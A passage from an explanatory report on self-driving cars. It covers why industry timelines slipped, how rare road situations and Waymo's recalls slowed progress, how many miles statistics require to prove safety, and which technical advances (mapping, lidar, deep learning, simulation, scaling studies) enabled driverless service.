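| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo served 5 at the end of 2025 |
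| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right: Waymo planned to reach 10 in 2026 |
| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Too pessimistic by about 8 years |

Brooks's 2021 review gives the first date as 2022, which would make that miss more than a year. He concedes most of the last miss. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He does not mark the prediction as a mistake, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

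So Brooks predicted how fast driverless taxis would spread much more accurately than the executives did, but he was less accurate than his own scoring suggests about when a good one would first exist. He also wrongly expected motorway lanes to be reserved for driverless cars, and in 2021 he wrote that nobody seemed to be working on them.

### Why the dates were too early

One cause is that companies reasoned from demonstrations. Baidu announced its first date just after a successful test in Beijing. When Brin spoke in 2012, Google's cars had driven about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention. By the rule used earlier for Stanley's clean run, that record is compatible with one failure every 17,000 miles or so, while American drivers had roughly one accident every 500,000 miles. Brin told the audience that 50,000 miles was not good enough and that the software still handed control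 to a human at roadworks, but he gave a date within five years.

Ammann said GM would be ready for the most complex environments in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. This reasoning works only if the remaining problems are as easy as the ones already solved. Engineers deal with common situations first, so early progress is a poor guide to the rest. Even when the car is finished, companies still have to build a business around it. Brooks wrote in 2018 that it is hard to turn ideas into reality and harder still to deploy them at scale, as a column in ArcaMax recalls.

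Loose definitions also made early dates easier to give. In August 2013 Nissan (2013) promised several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" by 2020, and spoke of true independence for old and disabled people. Eleven months later Nissan (2014) kept the date but said drivers would remain in control and "at the wheel", unlike in the completely self-driving cars that others were testing. It now planned a series of features, from a traffic-jam pilot in 2016 to crossing city junctions before the end of the decade. As Nissan describes it, this is driver assistance, which would not give independence to someone who cannot drive. By 2020 much of the industry had narrowed its aim in a similar way, from Level 5 to Level 4, according to an industry executive quoted by IEEE Spectrum.

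The third cause is that early dates helped companies attract investors, engineers and partners. GM told investors that one self-driving car could bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary car. Fortune (2017) reported that GM also promised rides much cheaper than Uber's or Lyft's. That income is worth far more to shareholders if it starts in two years than in ten. Ford's press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), combined the 2021 date with a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. Ford had to convince engineers who could choose Google instead that it would succeed. Lyft put its five-year forecast in slides that invited other companies to run their driverless cars on its network.

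Tesla had the most to gain, because it also sold the promise to drivers. Brooks writes that many buyers paid for its self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis when they weren't using them. In his 2021 review, he said that Musk's predictions had inflated the share price. Tesla's market value is now $1.68 trillion, about 196 times the profit analysts expect for 2027, and Ehsan argues that this valuation is already based on Musk's timetable.

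But the need to raise money or sell cars cannot be the whole explanation. Foxx had no shares or cars to sell, yet he too expected driverless cars everywhere within ten years. Researchers without a product also disagreed widely. IEEE Spectrum describes a review of academic forecasts in which one study predicted that shared driverless vehicles would cover 20% of all miles in 2040, and another predicted 70% by 2035.

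### Honest error or salesmanship?

A group of Tesla investors sued for fraud in February 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about when the cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", a legal term for optimism so vague that investors should not rely on it. The judge did not decide whether Musk believed what he said, and dismissed the case without prejudice, so the investors could file again. The term would be a poor fit for some of his forecasts, such as a million robotaxis in 2020, which has both a number and a date.

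Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether a date was sincere. It probably was if the company built its budgets, parts orders and engineering schedules around the date its chief executive gave in public, and probably wasn't if the engineers were working to a later one. Investors can usually demand such documents only after their lawsuit survives the first motion to dismiss, and this lawsuit did not.

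A forecaster's response to a miss is easier to observe. Someone who honestly misses by years should allow more time on the next attempt, or stop giving dates. GM stopped giving dates, although only five months before its deadline. Musk, after a long run of misses, allowed less time in 2020–2023 than he had in 2013–2016. He has also admitted the problem, saying in July 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be again, and in October 2024 that he tends to be a little optimistic about time frames. He could be sincerely optimistic and never correct for it, or he could be in the habit of using early dates to sell and adding a disclaimer. Either way, an investor would have done better to add several years to each of his dates than to believe them.

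## Why do rare situations make the last part of the problem so slow?

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Another RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), gives 190 reported crashes over the same distance, or one every 526,000 miles. So human drivers complete more than 99.9998% of their miles without a reported crash.

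A self-driving car that succeeded on 99.9% of its miles would fail about once a month if it drove 12,000 miles a year. An average human driver driving the same distance each year would go about 44 years between reported crashes. If every failure were a crash, engineers would have to remove 998 of every 1,000 failures for the car to match the human driver.

### An illustration of the long tail

The failures that remain at 99.9% are hard to remove because most come from the long tail, the many kinds of road situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this slows progress.

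Suppose that each mile of driving presents one situation, and rank the kinds of situation from the most common (*k* = 1) downwards.

1. Let the probability of meeting kind *k* in a given mile be *p*(*k*) = *C* × *k*^(−*a*). The constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is possible only if *a* is above 1. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail, with more of the driving made up of rare kinds.
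2. In *n* miles, a fleet meets kind *k* about *n* × *p*(*k*) times. It has almost certainly met the kinds for which this number is well above 1, and has probably not met those for which it is well below 1.
3. The border between the two is where *n* × *p*(*k*) = 1. Solving for *k* gives *K* = (*C* × *n*)^(1/*a*).
4. The share of driving that the fleet has not yet met is roughly the total probability of all kinds beyond *K*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives *C* × *K*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1).
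5. Putting in the value of *K* from step 3, the share is proportional to *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)).

| *a* | Unmet share falls as | Miles needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *n*^(−2/3) | about 32 times as many |
| 2 | *n*^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | *n*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | *n*^(−1/6) | 1 million times as many |

With *a* = 2, a fleet that had driven 1 million miles would still meet a new kind of situation about every 1,300 miles. After 100 million miles, it would meet one about every 13,000 miles, or roughly once a year for a car driven 12,000 miles a year. Waymo announced its *First million rider-only miles* (2023) in February 2023, and had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. In the model, that increase in miles would have cut the unmet share by a factor of about 16 if *a* is 2, and by only 6 or 7 if *a* is 1.5.

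This would explain why early progress, such as Stanley's twentyfold improvement in seven months, misled people. By 2019, the industry had reached the slower part of the curve. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review from that year, attributed the slowdown to city hazards that were too diverse, and dangerous cases that were too rare, for engineers to model adequately. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, thought that self-driving cars would probably never drive in all conditions.

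The model overestimates failures because it assumes that cars fail in every new kind of situation. With *a* = 2, it predicts that a fleet that has driven as far as Waymo's would still fail about once every 21,000 miles. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports six collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 167,000 miles, counting any contact, however minor. So either the tail is thinner than in the example, or the cars cope with most situations that are new to them, as engineers hope learned driving models will.

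Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff, who assisted at 161,824 stops in that quarter by Hubbard's count, or about one every 200 miles. Boss's engineers had estimated one every 18 miles on DARPA's much easier course. If each Waymo stop counted as a failure, the cars would succeed on only 99.5% of their miles. Remote assistance therefore lets a company open a driverless service long before the car can handle every situation alone. The rate of assistance per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, although new areas may have brought new problems.

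### Rare failures in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describe several of these failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years before a flood on a fast road exposed it. Waymo first shrank the operating domain by keeping cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

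Roadworks, which the DARPA races left out, were still a problem in 2026. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Despite these changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software in June.

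The school bus case shows how a software update can create a rare failure. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A long-standing feature moves Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while children might be crossing.

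Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. By mid-November, the cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, though it had led to no collisions. The fleet was driving almost 15 million miles a month, so it received about one citation every 2 million miles. Many incidents probably led to no citation. But even if there were five times as many incidents as citations, a 100,000-mile test before the release would have had a 78% chance of encountering none.

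By 17 November, Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district knew of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, so the human standard here is poor. But the recalled software fault did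 not cause this incident, so fixing it could not have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have helped, because Waymo drove perhaps five times as many miles in the year after it as in the two months between the faulty release and the fix. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents by three-quarters, most of them would have come afterwards. But a year after Waymo thought it had solved the problem, the regulator was still trying to establish the causes.

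On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that this had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests at once that some waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before moving the rest.

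These cases also show how a large fleet differs from thousands of separate drivers. Its cars run the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so one rare event can make many of them fail on the same day. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a larger case in Wuhan in April 2026, when Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

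Most rare failures do not hurt anyone. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway, though it was not approved for freeways, and it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

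It is hard to write a general rule for when a car should stop and when it should move. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and the car ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In that case, the car should have moved. But in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved after a crash and dragged a woman trapped underneath it.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

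Even if engineers had fixed every rare fault, they would need a long time to show it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were as safe as human drivers, using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark.

The method is the one applied earlier to Stanley's clean run. If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, 95% confidence requires a run of *n* miles so long that a car with exactly that rate would finish it without a death only 5% of the time:

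(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is below a tiny rate *F* per mile takes about 3/*F* miles without a death. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed to measure a rate to within 20%, and to show that a car is better than human drivers when it really is 20% better.

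| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, if no such event happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

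The miles needed rise with the inverse square of the difference between the car and the human driver, so a car that is only 5% better than humans on deaths needs 215 billion miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles when the car is much safer. By the same kind of calculation, if a car's death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that it was lower. The study's largest mileage estimates therefore apply to cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

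### Why 275 million miles did not settle the matter

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million mark. Three months earlier it had reported 220.6 million, so the fleet was driving about 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

But those miles included fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn into a car park when a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died. With two deaths, the distance needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles rises from 275 million to about 580 million miles.

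Deaths caused by another driver should be included in Waymo's count because the human benchmark includes every death, regardless of fault. Leaving out those that were not Waymo's fault would bias the comparison in its favour. But the comparison is unfair to Waymo in how it counts crashes between vehicles. The benchmark divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the miles of both cars. If we count every fatal crash that a Waymo is involved in, we should do the same for each human-driven car. Police-reported crashes in the US involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that held for fatal crashes too, the human benchmark would rise to about 2 per 100 million miles, and the miles required with two deaths would fall by a factor of almost two, to about 320 million.

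The roads also differ. The 1.09 figure covers all American driving, including snow, country roads and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow, and mostly from ordinary streets rather than freeways. The direction of the bias is unclear, since dense cities have more crashes per mile but lower speeds. Waymo advises against using a national average and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths in the places where it operates.

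The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became better at protecting people. A driverless car that was as safe as human drivers in one year could be less safe than human drivers in a later year.

The most serious difficulty is that the software keeps changing. The 271.3 million miles combine every release that Waymo has used without a driver since 2020. Waymo defends this on the grounds that researchers routinely pool different versions of other safety systems and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable if each release is at least about as safe as the one before. But the school bus fault appeared in a single release, and driving before August 2025 could not have revealed it. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, its cars would drive only about 23 million miles on a release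 used for six weeks, less than a tenth of the 275 million.

### What money can buy

Money can shorten much of this wait, because the wait depends on how long it takes to drive a given number of miles, and a larger fleet drives them sooner. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars, which was more than any company had in 2016. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, questions this assumption. It calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while RAND's 100 cars would take 400 years.

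Waymo took almost six years of public driverless service to reach 271 million miles, but it drove more than half of them in the last nine months. At its spring 2026 pace, it would need about 55 years to drive the 11 billion miles in the table, or about 11 years with the 20,000 vehicles it plans to have by the end of 2027. Even at the spring 2026 pace, it would reach the 580 million miles that might be enough for a much safer car around the end of 2027.

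A company can collect the miles it needs to prove its cars are safe only by putting them on the road before it has that proof. A safety driver makes testing less dangerous but also prevents some of the crashes that engineers are trying to count, so the engineers have to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend small pilot services, and rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in. Waiting also risks lives, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime.

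Companies can also pay for simulation and staged tests on closed tracks, which let engineers repeat a rare event thousands of times once they know about it, instead of waiting for it to happen again. They can hire more remote staff, so that a sudden rush of requests for help does not leave cars stopped in the road.

Extra cars help much less with events that affect a whole city at once. If a company has 1,000 cars in San Francisco during a major power cut, it gets 1,000 views of one event. It does not learn how the cars would handle a cut that lasted three days or happened during an evacuation. Operating in more cities helps, but the company must still wait for some situations that occur only in certain weather or at certain times of the school year.

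A company also cannot buy the evidence on a new release in advance. Engineers have to release the software, find out what goes wrong, correct it and then watch the corrected version. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so more staff cannot do them all at once. In the school bus case, the fix reached every car eight weeks after the first known incident, and the regulator was still checking the result a year later.

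The rarer a failure is, the longer a company needs to detect it. With a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, a company should notice a large rise in injury crashes within weeks, and a fault that causes one citation every 2 million miles within a month or so. A doubling of the death rate could go undetected for years, because even at the human rate the fleet would have only about two deaths a year.

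### Do simulation and minor crashes give the answer sooner?

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so companies can use them to find out earlier whether a car is dangerous. This has already worked for injuries. Waymo reports about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, a difference far too large to be chance.

One weakness is that people often do not report their crashes. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction.

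It is less certain that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. In most of the crashes Understanding AI reviewed, another driver hit a Waymo from behind, often while it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Fatal crashes more often involve high speed, alcohol or people without seat belts. A driverless car has no drunk driver and keeps to the speed limit, which is a reason to expect fewer deaths as well. But a rare software fault on a fast road could cause deaths without first causing many minor injuries. The injury record therefore makes it likely that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers, but it doesn't show by how much.

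Simulation can test fatal situations directly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because software that follows traffic rules will usually avoid starting a crash that a human started by breaking them.

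However, such a test contains only crashes that humans have had, so it cannot show how often a self-driving car will make mistakes that a human would not, such as stopping for a school bus and then deciding that it is in the bus's way. Engineers can invent new situations and vary old ones, but they have to think of the right variation. Waymo validated the school bus fix before installing it, but incidents continued. In December 2025, a simulation of one car crossing at a dark traffic light would probably have gone well, since thousands of real cars crossed without trouble. To find the fault, engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with the people answering its requests.

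In 2023, Waymo used early evidence from just 1 million driverless miles, reconstructed crashes and collision-avoidance tests to argue that its cars could reduce injuries and deaths. The next 270 million miles supported the claim about injuries. Over those miles, its cars also encountered floods, cones, school buses and a large power cut, and Waymo began to fix each problem only after its cars had made a mistake on a public road.

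## What technical changes made driverless service possible?

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without the protection of a green arrow. The turn uses every part of a self-driving car's software, so it is a good example of how Boss, the winner of the 2007 race, worked and what engineers have replaced since.

### A left turn in 2007

Urmson and colleagues describe software that would have handled the turn in roughly six steps.

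1. Sensing. Boss carried lidars, radars, cameras and satellite positioning. Its main lidar, a spinning Velodyne unit with 64 laser beams, had a range of at most 70 metres. The team therefore mounted longer-range sensors in two movable pods above the front doors, and the software pointed them at oncoming traffic. The team relied mostly on lasers and radar because camera images were richer but harder to interpret.
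2. Locating the car. Satellite positioning could be accurate to 10 cm, but a little overhanging vegetation could interrupt the correction signal for half an hour. Boss also used lasers to find painted lane markings, which are brighter than the road around them, and compared them with a map that the team had traced by hand from aerial images.
3. Recognising objects. The software fitted boxes to the laser and radar readings, and its test for vehicles looked only at movement and location. As a result, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.
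4. Predicting movement. The software assumed that cars on a road would follow their lanes. At a junction, where a driver has a choice of lanes, it considered each of them.
5. Choosing when to go, and by what path. The software added up the time Boss needed to complete the turn from a standstill, the delay in its own computers and a safety margin. It also estimated when each oncoming car would arrive, using a slightly pessimistic speed. Boss could go only if every car would arrive later than the required time, and only after this had been true for a full second. The software then generated a set of possible paths and picked the best by its smoothness, its distance from obstacles and how closely it followed the lane.
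6. Control. Electric motors turned the steering column and pressed the brake pedal to follow that path.

If the turn takes 5 seconds, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the margin is 1 second, Boss needs a gap of 6.5 seconds. An oncoming car 80 metres away at 30 mph would arrive in about 6 seconds, so Boss would wait. If the car were 120 metres away, it would arrive in about 9 seconds, and Boss would go after the one-second check. Both distances are beyond the range of the main lidar, so Boss used the pods to detect cars that far away.

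Engineers had written all of these rules and tuned the numbers in them by hand. A mistake in one part could therefore cause errors in another. During qualifying, the software predicted that other cars were about to enter Boss's lane because the team had drawn some lanes incorrectly on the map. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds and then drove across the centre line for a while.

A left turn in a real city is harder because the car has to read a traffic light, give way to people crossing the side street and perhaps understand an oncoming driver who waves it through. Most later progress came from replacing rules written by engineers with better measurements or with software that learns from examples.

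### Maps made in advance

Boss needed clear lane markings to find its position, and many city streets have none. *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun, 2007), from Stanford, describes a method that uses the whole road surface instead. A car with lidar first drives along a street and maps how strongly each small patch of ground reflects infrared light. A car can later find its position, with an error of around 10 cm, by matching its lidar readings to this map.

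An improved version followed in 2010 from Levinson and Thrun, in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*. Their map stored two numbers for each 15 cm square: its average brightness and how much that brightness had varied. The software tried every possible position within a few metres of the satellite estimate and applied Bayes' rule:

P(position | scan, map) ∝ P(scan | position, map) × P(position)

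The last term comes from satellite and motion sensors. The software calculates the middle term by multiplying together a factor of about exp(−*d*²/2*s*²) for every square, where *d* is the difference in brightness between the map and the new scan, and *s* is their combined variation. *s* is large where traffic often passes, so a mismatch there has little effect. This let the car find its position even with a bus alongside, where satellite positioning alone was wrong by a metre or more. The Stanford car drove hundreds of miles in dense traffic, on narrow streets where earlier methods had not been good enough.

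This advance came from university researchers who were also building Google's cars. Driving companies then paid to map whole cities and keep the maps up to date. The car still has to notice the cones when a road crew has closed a lane since the last map update. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as one more input alongside the sensors, most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads.

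### Better and cheaper lidar

Boss's engineers concluded that no sensor on the market was good enough for city driving. The Velodyne came closest, but it was bulky and its beams were too far apart at long range. It was also expensive. Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* gives a price of about $80,000 for the 64-beam model and $8,000 for a later 16-beam model.

Google's project stopped using Velodyne's lidar in 2012. By January 2017, Waymo's engineers had cut the cost of lidar by more than 90%, according to Fortune (2017), which implies less than $7,500 for a unit that had cost $75,000. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo (2026) announced in February that this cheaper system would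 start driving without anyone at the wheel.

The largest fall in lidar prices came from another market, driver assistance. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped 1.62 million lidars in 2025 on revenue of $432.9 million, according to Hesai (2026), so average revenue per unit was at most about $270. In the second quarter of 2026, the average was about $200, calculated from the figures in Pulse 2.0's *Hesai*, and 77% of the units went into driver assistance. Robotaxis probably use more expensive models than the average, but they still benefit from the mass production. Gasgoo's *Hesai Technology to double planned annual lidar production capacity* (2026) lists Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai among the robotaxi companies that use Hesai's lidars, with up to eight on a vehicle.

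Driverless-car projects created the early demand for lidar and Waymo designed its own sensors, while Chinese electronics companies made lidar cheap by selling it to ordinary carmakers.

### Deep learning, for recognition and then for prediction

Boss's rule for recognising vehicles did not work for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb who had not moved, or for a traffic light, whose colour a laser cannot measure. Deep learning handles such cases by training a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on labelled examples. An algorithm gradually changes the numbers until the network gives the right labels.

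The breakthrough came from general research on image recognition, outside the driving companies. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The network's error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games. Driving companies then adapted the method and supplied labelled pictures of roads.

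Google's project was already three years old by then. The project first used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green, and gradually moved to fewer and larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo found the small models too hard to maintain as the service grew.

Even with better recognition, self-driving cars still had to predict what other people would do next. When a car turns across traffic, an oncoming driver may speed up or slow down to let it through, depending partly on what the turning car does. A rule that cars follow their lanes can't predict the driver's choice or account for the turning car's effect on it.

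Waymo's MotionLM learned to predict how road users respond to one another. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes it as treating driving like a conversation. The model divides movement into short steps and represents each step as one "word" from a fixed vocabulary. It then predicts each road user's next word from the scene and everything all of them have done so far, so it can represent an oncoming car that brakes because a turning car has edged forward.

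In 2023, Waymo adapted an advance from outside the driving industry to develop MotionLM, a learned prediction model. Its design is close to that of a large language model, and both use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text.

### Simulation that reacts

Engineers can replay a recorded left turn to test new software, but the recording is little use once the software does something different. If the car now turns a second earlier, the recorded oncoming car doesn't react. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to what the car does. Engineers can also use these simulations for reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

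Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that looks for poor driving in the fleet's records from real roads. Waymo generates better ways of handling those situations, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. The simulator can also change the weather or the time of day in a recorded scene and create artificial camera and lidar data to match.

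Self-driving companies had to build much of this themselves, because they needed realistic traffic and detailed models of their own sensors. The image generation and reinforcement learning methods came mostly from wider AI research.

### From sensors to steering in one model

In all the systems described so far, each part passes a summary to the next. Boss's planner received maps of obstacles and a list of rectangles with predicted movements, so it had no way to use a driver's hand gesture. An "end-to-end" system removes these summaries by using one neural network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. Training adjusts the whole network together.

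By 1989, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon called ALVINN was steering a van from camera images. Large networks and much faster chips later made this end-to-end approach practical for city driving, and Tesla adopted it in the driver assistance software it released widely in early 2024. Wayve and Waabi, two newer companies, are also developing end-to-end systems. The main technologies came from wider AI and electronics research, though driving companies have done much of the work of applying them to roads.

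One part of Waymo's main model combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for immediate reactions. A slower part uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can suggest turning around. Waymo says such a model is too slow to control the car and judges space too poorly to drive on its own. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

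The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to copy it. A separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo's system differs less from an end-to-end system than people suggest in public debate. Waymo also trains the parts of its model together, from sensor data to driving decisions. But the model represents objects and lanes explicitly at an intermediate stage, so engineers and the checking system can inspect them.

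### Does driving improve with more data and computing?

Language models improve predictably as developers increase computing, data and model size. If driving models do the same, a company can improve them by buying more chips and driving more miles. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) tested this on models similar to MotionLM.

The study used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Its 84 models had from 900,000 to 118 million adjustable numbers each and were trained with seven amounts of computing that spanned a more than hundredfold range. Each model received five seconds of a scene and predicted the next eleven. The main measure was loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the road users actually did.

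The loss fell steadily as computing increased. The best model size grew with computing to the power of 0.63, and the best number of training examples to the power of 0.44. So with ten times as much computing, the best model is about four times as large and trains on nearly three times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. The smaller size suits a car, which has to run the model on board and react quickly.

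The improvement also slowed down. A curve with a floor fitted the results better than one that kept falling towards zero:

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *L*∞

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *b* is negative and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. Some loss may be unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what another driver will do. But Baniodeh and colleagues thought the remaining loss more likely arose because the dataset was too small, its examples overlapped and the models received too little detail about each scene.

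A model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly, so the team also let the models drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Every tenth of a second, a model generated 128 possible plans, and the software chose one that was close to the others and made good progress. A run failed if the car collided or if it travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased, though the improvement again slowed. The team cautioned that the range tested was too small to establish a law for driving performance.

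The study did not show how fast rare, dangerous failures decline. It counted collisions and overly slow drives as the same kind of failure and gave no separate rate for collisions. The data could not have contained many serious events. At average American rates, 5.6 million miles of driving would be expected to produce about 11 reported crashes and 0.06 deaths. Since most driving is ordinary, a model can greatly improve its average by getting better at ordinary driving without fixing its worst mistakes.

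It also did not test end-to-end driving from cameras, because the models received the positions of road users, lanes and traffic lights already worked out.

Results from 2026 suggest that adding miles alone has limits. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of large models that locate objects around a car, found that more computing helped, but not as strongly or regularly as is common in language models. It attributed this to imperfect automatic labels and repetitive driving data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), which studied models that generate video of driving, used a curve that levels off at a floor, like Waymo's.

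The choice of data may matter more than the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare situations helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. This approach helps only with situations that engineers already know about.

### Waymo's design and Tesla's

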